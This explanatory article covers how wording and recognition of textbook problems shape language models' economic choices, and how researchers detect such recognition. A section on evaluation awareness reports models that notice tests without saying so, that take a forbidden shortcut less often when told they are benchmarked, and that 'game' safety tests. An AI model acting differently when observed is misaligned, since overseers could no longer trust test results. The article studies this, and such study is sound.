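# How prompt wording changes the economic choices of language models: recognition of textbook problems and tests with reframed prompts

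## Economic choice problems and why familiarity matters

Economists study choice with a small set of standard problems, such as choosing between a sure payment and a gamble, two prisoners each deciding whether to confess, or sharing a sum of money with a stranger. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from an enormous body of text how to continue the text it is given, called the prompt, which is usually its only information about the problem at hand. Some researchers want a cheap substitute for human subjects, while others want to know how the models themselves make choices about money and risk. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) note in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that banks and financial technology firms already use language models for financial advice and risk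 assessment.

A *textbook problem* is a decision problem or game that many authors discuss in print, usually under a name and with a well-known answer. Its wording probably occurs many times in a model's training text, often with the answer a few lines below. *Recognition* means that a model identifies a prompt as an instance of such a problem, whether or not its output mentions this. A model that recognises a problem may simply repeat the published answer, in which case its choice is poor evidence of what it would do with a loan or a supply contract.

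### Lotteries, risk and dominance

In economics, a *lottery* is an option that consists of possible payoffs and their probabilities. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, stresses that the word is technical. An operation with a known success rate counts as a lottery, and so does a bond, if the chooser knows the probabilities or finds it reasonable to act as if she did.

Suppose someone can choose between $45 for sure and a lottery that pays $100 with 50% probability and nothing otherwise. The *expected value* of a lottery is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. This lottery's expected value is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, so someone who cares only about expected value chooses it over the $45.

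Standard theory puts utility, a number for how desirable an outcome is, in the place of dollars. The *expected utility* of a lottery L with payoffs x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount of money she receives. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while the sure $45 has a utility of about 6.7, so she takes the $45. She is *risk averse*, meaning that she would rather receive a lottery's expected value for certain than play the lottery. Her certainty equivalent, the sure sum she finds as good as the gamble, is $25.

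But someone who is only slightly risk averse takes the gamble. If their utility is money to the power 0.9, for example, the certainty equivalent rises to about $46. Neither choice is a mistake, which is why the problem can measure a preference.

Some choice problems do have a correct answer. An option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Suppose the gamble pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and a third option pays $110 on heads. Both pay nothing on tails. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the third option over the $100 gamble, whatever their attitude to risk. A chooser who takes the $100 gamble instead has made an error or misread the offer.

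Economists traditionally infer what people want from what they choose, and they call the result *revealed preference*. A *stated preference* is what someone says when asked about their attitudes or principles. A language model can supply both, since it can describe itself as cautious and can also make choices. Because a model normally picks its words partly at random, a single answer is weak evidence. The *choice share*, the fraction of repeated runs in which the model picks a given option, is a more useful measure.

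### The prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Two cooperators get the reward R each, and two defectors get the punishment P each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In the table, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the row player's payoff comes first.

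| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates for Row, and the same is true for Column. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs.

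When the game is repeated, defecting may no longer be the best choice, because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. If both players know which round is the last, they can reason backwards from it, and the standard conclusion is still to defect throughout. If another round is always possible, players can sustain cooperation. Suppose each further round happens with probability q, and the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. With the payoffs in the table, steady cooperation earns an expected total of 3/(1 − q). Defecting earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + q/(1 − q). Cooperation therefore does at least as well whenever q is at least one half. So a prompt that doesn't specify whether the game will be repeated omits information that can change the best choice.

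The *dictator game* is simpler: one player decides how to divide money between herself and a second player, who has no say.

### How a description can change a choice

Most theories of rational choice assume *invariance*, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to the same choice. A *framing effect* is a failure of invariance in which changing the description changes the choice, even though the outcomes stay the same.

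The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. Another 155 students read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In this group, 22% chose the certain program. Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical", since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

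Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they see gains and seek it when they see losses. The effect also occurs with money. Bini and colleagues use a pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky's earlier work. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for sure and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for sure and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second.

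Taste alone can't explain all of these choices. In another of the 1981 problems, students made two choices side by side, and 73% took a sure gain of $240 together with a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Combined, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is a larger gain and a smaller loss at the same odds. When 86 other people saw the options already combined, all of them chose the better one.

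### Language models as experimental subjects

A person who has just answered one version of the disease problem may notice that the other version offers the same choice, which is a good reason to use separate groups. A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless the researcher supplies it, so the same model can answer both versions repeatedly. However, its training data may include the 1981 paper, so it may already recognize the problem.

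This worry dates from the earliest research. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested an early OpenAI model as if it were a participant in classic experiments. GPT-3 answered six of twelve short scenarios correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. Binz and Schulz did not conclude that it could pass for a human subject, because these famous scenarios, or similar ones, were probably in its training data, and small changes to them led it to wrong answers. One familiar puzzle gives the total price of a bat and a ball, says that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and asks for the price of the ball. People often wrongly answer ten cents. When the puzzle was changed to say, nonsensically, that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered ten cents. Binz and Schulz therefore turned to tasks that a program could generate,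 including more than 13,000 choices between gambles. On those choices, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, said that a proper test requires the absence of prior data, since a model might otherwise just repeat the old results. They conceded that this is hard to enforce on a model that someone else has trained, so they wrote new material for three of their four experiments. They did not do so for the ultimatum game, the only economic game in the set. In this game, one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it.

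In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) complained that many studies still took prompts from published experiments without changing the wording or the order of the tasks. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, called this problem "data leakage" and gave Kahneman and Tversky's questions as an example. He argued that if researchers can't rule leakage out, much of the experimental approach loses its validity.

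Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, are less worried about memorisation. They contrast a bad game theory student, who has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and doesn't know what to do when the payoffs change, with a good student, who has memorised what an equilibrium is and can find one in a game she has never seen. They suggest that models often resemble the good student.

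Part of their evidence is that models failed to match the human results in published dictator games, although the paper with those results is almost certainly in the training data. Llama-3-70B tended to favour its own payoff, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model tended to favour the largest total payoff. This is evidence against the idea that models copy human percentages. It is weaker evidence against recognition, because the literature on a famous problem usually contains at least two answers, the one theorists derive and the one people gave, and a model could draw on either.

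Horton and colleagues also reworded a well-known fairness question, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. In one new version, a bakery raises the price of bread before a holiday. GPT-4 was told to answer as a socialist, a libertarian or someone in between. Its judgments followed much the same pattern in the new settings, with characters further to the left rating the increase as less fair. This is reassuring evidence that the differences between assigned characters don't depend on the original wording, but it is little evidence of what a model prefers without an assigned character.

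The disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone who wants to predict human behaviour may be glad that a model has learned the findings of economics, as Horton and colleagues point out. Someone who wants to measure the model's own preferences has to treat the same knowledge as contamination. For example, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus*, fitted utility functions to the choices of language models in games from behavioural economics. If the models' recognition of the games affected their choices, it also affected the fitted functions. The researchers tested each model's competence before each game, a precaution worth copying. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the test for gambles. All these models are now obsolete, but the problem of method remains.

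### Three routes from wording to choice

Suppose a model chooses a sure $45 over a 50% chance of $100 in 80 of 100 runs. When the prompt presents the same choice as one between two securities with those payoffs, the model chooses the sure payment in 50 of 100 runs. The drop has at least three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the model recognized the problem. The *original wording*, meaning the wording used in textbooks and the first experiments, looks like an exercise on risk aversion, and the model may have given the usual answer to such exercises. The version about securities gave it less of a cue to do so.

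Reframing a prompt can also change a model's choices because the new setting brings different norms. Many people would say an investor should accept some risk for a higher return, while someone with a single windfall may reasonably take a certain payoff. Tversky and Kahneman held that the way a person frames a decision depends partly on norms and habits, and the human writing that models are trained on is full of both. A model that responds to the setting in this way may not have recognised a textbook problem at all, and its attitude to risk may be steady within each setting.

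The remaining route is surface format, meaning the order of the options, their labels and the layout of the question. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a logic puzzle about four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and it correctly chose to turn over A and 7. When they listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. Hagendorff and colleagues describe a tendency to rely on whatever comes late in the prompt, and another to produce words that are common in the training data. They recommend shuffling the order of the answers across runs because rewriting a problem is likely to change such details unintentionally.

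A difference in choice shares doesn't by itself show which of the three routes caused it. The routes could also affect choices without producing a difference, since recognition could push a model towards the sure payment in the old wording as much as caution about investments does in the new one.

### Reframed prompts and altered problems

Researchers who suspect that a model has recognized a textbook problem rewrite it in two ways that are easy to confuse. A *reframed prompt* changes the wording and setting but keeps the same options, payoffs, probabilities and information. An *altered problem* keeps familiar wording but changes the payoffs or rules, so the well-known answer may no longer apply.

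The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between reframing a problem and changing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells a second story with the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. Each must decide whether to hand theirs over. Keeping the cap dominates giving it away, just as defecting does in the original, so a prompt that uses this story is a reframed prisoner's dilemma. Swapping the 5 and the 3 in the original payoff table changes the game to a stag hunt, even if the story about the prisoners stays the same. Cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator, while defecting is still the better reply to a defector. A model that defects because "defection dominates" is solving the prisoner's dilemma instead of the game in the prompt.

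With a reframed prompt, invariance implies that the choice should stay the same, so a change means that the wording matters somehow. With an altered problem, the best choice may differ, and the test is whether the model notices. The nonsense question about the bat was a test of this kind, and GPT-3 failed it. However, a model may also fail because it takes an odd payoff for a misprint and corrects it. A model that solves the stag hunt correctly has shown that it can read a payoff table, but it may still recite a familiar answer to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If a researcher changes both the story and the payoffs in the same prompt, there is no way to tell which change affected the choice.

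## Finding out whether a model recognises the problem

Rewriting a prompt takes work, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model recognised the original wording. The easiest check is to search text the model has already written for signs of recognition. Asking the model what a prompt describes requires a second run. A completion test, in which the model fills a gap in the original text, requires some care over what to remove, and a probe requires access to the model's internal activations. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from research on whether models notice that someone is testing them. Researchers have hardly applied these methods to economic problems.

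### Searching the reasoning trace

Many current models write out a *reasoning trace*, in which they work towards an answer before giving it. A researcher can search the trace for the problem's name, its authors and its standard solution. Search terms might include "Kahneman" and "framing effect" for the disease problem, or "dominant strategy" and "tit for tat" (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move) for the prisoner's dilemma. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, so researchers often have a second language model read and score the traces.

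If the problem's name appears in the reasoning trace but not in the prompt, the model identified the problem by itself in the same run as the choice. Asking the model afterwards can't establish this. Someone still has to read the surrounding passage, because a model may mention the prisoner's dilemma only to point out that the prompt describes a different game.

A reasoning trace that never mentions the problem is much weaker evidence, because the model may still have recognised it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

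*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the institute's tests of two Claude models. When the testers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, detected 45.5%. But the models' rate of mentioning a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who read only the traces would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

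### Asking the model what the prompt describes

The next method is to paste the prompt into a fresh conversation and ask the model what it describes and where it comes from, without asking for a choice. The question should be open, because asking "Is this the prisoner's dilemma?" gives the model the name and encourages it to say yes.

The timing of the question also matters. If it comes before the choice in the same conversation, the problem's name is in the model's context when it chooses, so the experiment now tests a named prisoner's dilemma. If it comes after the choice, the model can read its own answer and reasoning, which may help it identify the problem. A fresh conversation avoids both difficulties but, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, it can't be used to establish whether the model recognised the prompt in the original run. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can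 identify the problem, but not whether this guided its choice.

If a model repeatedly fails to name the problem when asked directly, it probably didn't explicitly identify it while choosing. This is more useful evidence than a reasoning trace that doesn't mention the problem. The model could still have learned the usual answer to that kind of wording without being able to say where it came from, and Hagendorff and colleagues warn that self-reports are of doubtful reliability in both people and language models.

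A model may also recognise a problem by working out its structure rather than by remembering the text. An economist who reads a new story about two farmers and a shared well may see at once that it is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models which trait or value each item in four psychological questionnaires measures. The average score was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits would give 0.2. They count this as contamination, but some of it is probably comprehension. One of their examples is "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and a careful reader who has never seen the questionnaire could guess that it concerns extraversion.

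For economic problems, this means that new wording can remove the cues to a remembered text but can't hide a payoff structure from a model that analyses it. Researchers therefore also need to ask the same question about newly invented problems with no famous counterpart, as a control. If a model calls 30% of those a prisoner's dilemma, a 60% rate for the original is weaker evidence of recognition than it would be alone.

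### Completing the original text

In a completion test, the researcher gives the model part of the original text and checks whether it can supply the rest. Han and colleagues removed the most informative word from each questionnaire item and asked the models to restore it. The models supplied the missing word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

Some words are easy to guess, so it is hard to say what a model with no memory of the text would score. As a rough baseline, Han and colleagues used the 10th-percentile score among their 21 models, which ranged from 16% to 41% depending on the questionnaire. The average score of 39% is not far above that. In a harder version of the test, they gave each model only the questionnaire's name and the item's number, and measured how similar its text was to the real item. The average similarity was 0.31, while a plain definition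 of the trait scored 0.32, so the typical model showed no sign of remembering individual items. GPT-5 did show signs of remembering them, with a similarity of 0.56.

The part of the problem that a researcher blanks out determines what the test measures. In the 1981 problem, most students chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, which has an expected value of $250. If the researcher blanks out the sure amount, a model that calculates will probably write $250, so a model that writes $240 is probably remembering. The 200 lives in the disease problem would be a poor choice of blank, because a model can get the number by taking a third of 600.

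Researchers can also test whether a model has memorised a problem's published result, rather than its wording. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test in which a model received a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and had to give the size of the published effect. The researchers flagged the paper as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. An equivalent test in economics would ask what percentage of students chose the certain program. It would not flag a model that has memorised only the direction of the effect, though that may be enough for the model to reproduce the human pattern.

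A model that can complete a problem's text has retained that text, or something close to it, from training. Failing to complete it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the problem, because the model may refuse to reproduce published text or may recognise a passage it can't recite, as most people can with a novel they have read. Neither result shows how the model made its choice.

### Training a probe

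When a model's weights are public, researchers can look at its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that looks for a direction in these numbers that separates two kinds of prompt. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair, x⁺, placed the model in a conversation with a real user, and the other, x⁻, placed it in a conversation with an AI evaluator. If a(x) stands for the activations at the last token of prompt x in some layer of the network, the probe's direction is the average difference

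v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

and the score of a new prompt is the component of its activations along v. A low score means that the prompt resembles the evaluator prompts.

In all six models, the probe separated real test questions from ordinary user requests better than chance. At the best layer, it ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random request over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when a second model read the outputs, it found no stated awareness of a test in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's scores correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether an output stated such awareness.

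The test questions and the user requests differ in subject and style, so the probe may be picking up those differences rather than showing that the models notice tests and rarely mention them. Checking this requires a record of the runs in which the model took a prompt for a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations with ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool, but none of the methods worked reliably. The sign is an imperfect label, since it depends on how well the training worked, but the result is a good reason not to trust a probe on its own.

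A linear probe for recognition of textbook problems would need pairs of prompts, each matching a problem's original wording with a reframed version. It should also be tested on problems that weren't in its training data. If a probe trained on the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game fails on the Allais paradox, it has probably learned to detect topics such as prisoners and sharing. Success on new problems would show that the model's activations carry information about familiarity, though the model may not use that information when it chooses. The information may also be present when the probe fails, but in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

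Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's output by *steering*, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model writes. Heidari and colleagues steered four models and raised the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. For an economic problem, researchers would measure whether steering changes the choice share.

### Grading traces

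Traces are what most researchers have, so it is worth grading them consistently. Three grades are enough:

- **Named:** the model names the problem, or an author or paper known for it.
- **Solution only:** the model uses the standard solution without naming the problem.
- **Neither:** the trace contains no name and no standard solution.

The middle grade is the hardest to interpret. A model that compares the payoffs and finds that defection dominates may have remembered the solution or worked it out, and the text can look the same either way. The researcher should therefore list the phrases that count as signs of recognition before reading any traces, and give most weight to those that the prompt doesn't call for. For example, mentioning tit for tat is a good sign of recognition when the prompt describes a single round, because the strategy only makes sense over repeated rounds. The researcher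 should also record wrong names separately, such as when a model calls a stag hunt a prisoner's dilemma.

Heidari and colleagues instructed their scoring model to give the lower grade in unclear cases, and that rule is sensible here too. Their scale has a drawback, though. Its top grade requires the tested model to adapt its behaviour to the test, so that grade can't be used as evidence that recognition affects behaviour. Whoever grades recognition should not see the tested model's final choice.

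In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs a single-round prisoner's dilemma 200 times without naming the game, grades the traces, and counts how often the model defects. She then separates the long traces from the short ones.

| Grade | Defections, all runs | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 74 of 100 (74%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Solution only | 28 of 50 (56%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
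| Neither | 16 of 50 (32%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The model defects in 80% of runs with long traces and 20% of runs with short ones, whatever the grade, so the difference in the column for all runs does not show that recognition makes the model defect. Perhaps a longer trace gives the model more room both to compare the payoffs, which leads it to defect, and to mention the game's name. In that case, naming the game has no effect on the model's choice.

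The split doesn't settle the question either. The model might write a long trace because it has recognised the game and is setting out the textbook analysis. Recognition would then cause defection through the longer analysis, and comparing traces of equal length would hide the effect. The model might also lean towards defecting from the start and mention the game's name as a justification.

A table showing the same choices in runs with and without a mention of the game would be just as hard to interpret. If the model recognised the game in every run but mentioned it in only half of them, recognition could have a large effect on every choice without producing a difference between the two groups. To learn whether recognition changes the choice, the researcher has to vary something that affects recognition, such as the wording, and randomly assign the versions to runs.

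### Recognising a problem and suspecting a test

A model can also suspect that someone is testing it, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This is different from recognising the problem. A model that helps a student with homework on the prisoner's dilemma recognises the game but has no reason to suspect a test, while an implausible story about an unfamiliar company may make a model suspect a test even if it doesn't connect the story to any known problem.

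Donnelly and colleagues counted remarks about facing a test question separately from remarks about being evaluated. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the original Qwen3.5-27B produced remarks about a test question in 34.5% of cases and never produced remarks about being evaluated. On a set of harmful requests, it produced remarks about being evaluated in 14% of cases and about a test question in 0.5%. A textbook problem in its original wording is much more like an exam question than like a harmful request, so we should expect remarks about a test question.

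Suspicion of a test could change an economic choice in either direction. A model that thinks it is sitting an economics exam might defect because that is the correct answer, while a model that thinks someone is assessing its character might cooperate. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a similar effect in safety tests at OpenAI, where models working on long tasks ran into warnings and restrictions. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was supposedly measuring had a large effect, and the correct objective shifted the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. If this carries over to economics, recognising a textbook problem may matter partly because it suggests to the model what the experimenter is measuring.

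A small experiment on newer models gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher peralice took a programming task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't clearly contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

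In some settings, models now often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a judge score its audit transcripts for signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed such signs, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As the essay rightly points out, these figures don't show the direction or size of the change in behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

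Researchers disagree about how much this awareness matters. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Other findings that Donnelly and colleagues review are mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models towards or away from test awareness, and the size and direction of the effects on behaviour differed between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or deleted remarks about testing in the traces of open-weight models, and the answers changed little or not at all.

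None of these experiments involved choices about money, so the size of the effect on economic preferences is unknown. A researcher can measure it by grading suspicion separately from recognition and varying the purpose stated in the prompt. For example, a third of the runs could state no purpose, a third could describe the task as a measure of economic reasoning, and a third as a measure of cooperation. If the choice share differs between the versions, the model is responding to the stated purpose, because the payoffs and the story are the same in all three.

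### Published recognition rates

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published figures on how often models recognise standard economic problems, either in the original wording or rewritten as a market decision. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares the designs of representative experiments in a table that covers details such as randomness settings, assigned characters, comprehension questions and invalid answers, but not whether the model recognised the problem.

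In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Ong (2026) prints a trace in which GPT-4o identifies the prisoner's dilemma although the prompt doesn't name it, but he doesn't say how many traces do this. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) called the two actions "blue" and "yellow" so that five small open models wouldn't recognise the game, but they don't report checking whether this worked. The models could reply only with a single letter, so there were no traces to search, but Gao and Raffo could easily have asked each model to describe the prompt in a fresh conversation.

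A recognition rate is useful when it is reported with the exact model version, the wording, the detection method, the rate on invented control problems and the number of runs. The number of runs matters most when few of them show recognition. If a model recognises a problem with probability p in each run, the probability of no recognition in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the recognition rate after n runs with no recognition. The limit is about 14% for 20 runs, the number Ong used in each condition, and about 1.5% for 200 runs. These limits apply only to recognition that the method can detect.

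## Testing recognition in games: removing the name, changing the labels, reversing the payoffs

The simplest way to vary whether a model recognizes a problem is to remove the words that identify it. Games suit this method. A prompt for the prisoner's dilemma needs only a payoff table and two action labels, so a researcher can remove the name, remove the story and replace the familiar labels, one change at a time, and see when the model's choice changes.

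### The procedure

The researcher starts from the original wording and makes the game harder to recognise in stages:

1. Run the game with its name, the prison story and the actions "cooperate" and "defect".
2. Delete the name, along with any other phrase that gives it away.
3. Replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels such as X and Y. Assign the labels at random in each run, so that a liking for the letter X doesn't look like a liking for cooperation.
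4. Repeat every wording with the payoffs of the two actions exchanged.

The exchange swaps the labels of the two moves and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. Two players who both "defect" now do better than two who both "cooperate", and "cooperate" is now the dominant move. A model that aims for the mutually beneficial outcome should therefore switch from "cooperate" to "defect", and a model that always plays the dominant move should switch from "defect" to "cooperate". A model that follows the words will keep choosing the same label.

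The exchanged version is an altered problem when it uses the familiar labels, but only another reframed prompt when it uses X and Y, because neither letter has a usual meaning in the game.

Two differences summarise the result. Let d be the percentage of runs in which the model picks "defect" (or the letter that replaces it) under the ordinary payoffs, and d′ the same percentage under the exchanged payoffs.

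payoff effect = d′ − d

label effect = 100 − (d + d′)

If only the payoffs matter, d′ = 100 − d and the label effect is zero; if only the labels matter, d′ = d and the payoff effect is zero. A positive payoff effect means the model leans towards the mutually beneficial action, and a negative one means it leans towards the dominant action. A model that always picks "cooperate" has a label effect of 100. Both effects are near zero for a model that chooses at random, so a small label effect is reassuring only if the payoff effect is large.

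The exchanged version should reuse the original numbers. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor changes nothing, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models cooperated at substantially different rates when the scale changed. To measure a preference, the prompt should also not give the model a goal. Gao and Raffo left out the game's name and the prison story, but they told each model to maximise its own payoff over a hundred rounds, so their experiment tests whether a model can find a profitable strategy.

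### Three wordings of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Ong ran most of this procedure on two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. The prompts described a repeated game, and Ong recorded the first-round choice. Each model either reasoned first or answered at once, with 20 runs in each condition. The table gives player A's payoffs in years in prison, so lower numbers are better.

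| A's action, B's action | Ordinary payoffs | Exchanged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 year | 3 years |
| Cooperate, defect | 5 years | 0 years |
| Defect, cooperate | 0 years | 5 years |
| Defect, defect | 3 years | 1 year |

The named wording described the game as an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The unnamed wording replaced that name with "a game" but kept the prisoners and the usual labels. The neutral wording described a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars. In the results below, Y counts as defecting, and the last two columns follow from the formulas above.

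| Wording | Model | Defects, ordinary | Defects, exchanged | Payoff effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Both models, with or without reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Unnamed | GPT-4o, reasoning | 0% | 35% | 35 | 65 |
| Unnamed | GPT-4o, no reasoning | 0% | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| Unnamed | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning | 10% | 15% | 5 | 75 |
| Unnamed | Mistral-Nemo, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
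| Neutral | GPT-4o, reasoning | 5% | 100% | 95 | −5 |
| Neutral | GPT-4o, no reasoning | 25% | 70% | 45 | 5 |
| Neutral | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning | 11% | 75% | 64 | 14 |
| Neutral | Mistral-Nemo, no reasoning | 0% | 90% | 90 | 10 |

With the name in the prompt, neither model ever chose "defect" under either payoff table. No consistent attitude to the payoffs leads to "cooperate" both times, although each choice is defensible alone. Opening with cooperation is reasonable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and "cooperate" is the dominant move under the exchanged payoffs. The choice probably comes from tit for tat, which both models cited in their reasoning traces along with its rule of starting with cooperation. The models had the right rule but applied it to the wrong action under the exchanged payoffs, where the action labelled "defect" plays the part of cooperation.

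Deleting the name helped GPT-4o but made almost no difference to Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o also adapted less often when it reasoned first (35% against 70% without reasoning). A possible reason appears in the trace where it identified the game on its own. It correctly copied the swapped prison sentences for matching choices, three years for mutual cooperation and one for mutual defection. It then wrote that a lone defector goes free and a lone cooperator serves five years, which is true of the textbook game but not of the one in the prompt. Ong suggests that reasoning may reinforce a model's presumptions. This is plausible but uncertain, because with so few runs a gap this large would arise about 6% of the time even if reasoning made no difference (Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts).

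With neutral wording, reasoning had the opposite association. GPT-4o's payoff effect was 95 when it reasoned and 45 when it didn't. It still recognised the structure of the game. One trace described choosing Y as a way to "test cooperation initially", and Y was the cooperative action under the exchanged payoffs, so GPT-4o could identify that action from the numbers and act on it. Recognition did no harm here, whereas in the unnamed wording GPT-4o filled in payoffs from memory.

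Besides changing the labels, the neutral wording turned prison years into dollars, prisoners into players and the game into a competition, so the experiment can't show how much the words "cooperate" and "defect" contributed on their own. The comparison of payoff tables within each wording, which is the strongest part of the design, doesn't have this problem.

### Separating the name from the labels

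*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) removed the cues in smaller steps. Each of four open-weight models played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, answering with only the name of an action. The first prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and stated its equilibrium, mutual defection, where neither player gains by switching actions alone. Later prompts left out the equilibrium, then replaced the game's name with a neutral description, then rescaled every payoff x to 2x + 1, and finally renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

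| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Named, equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Unnamed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

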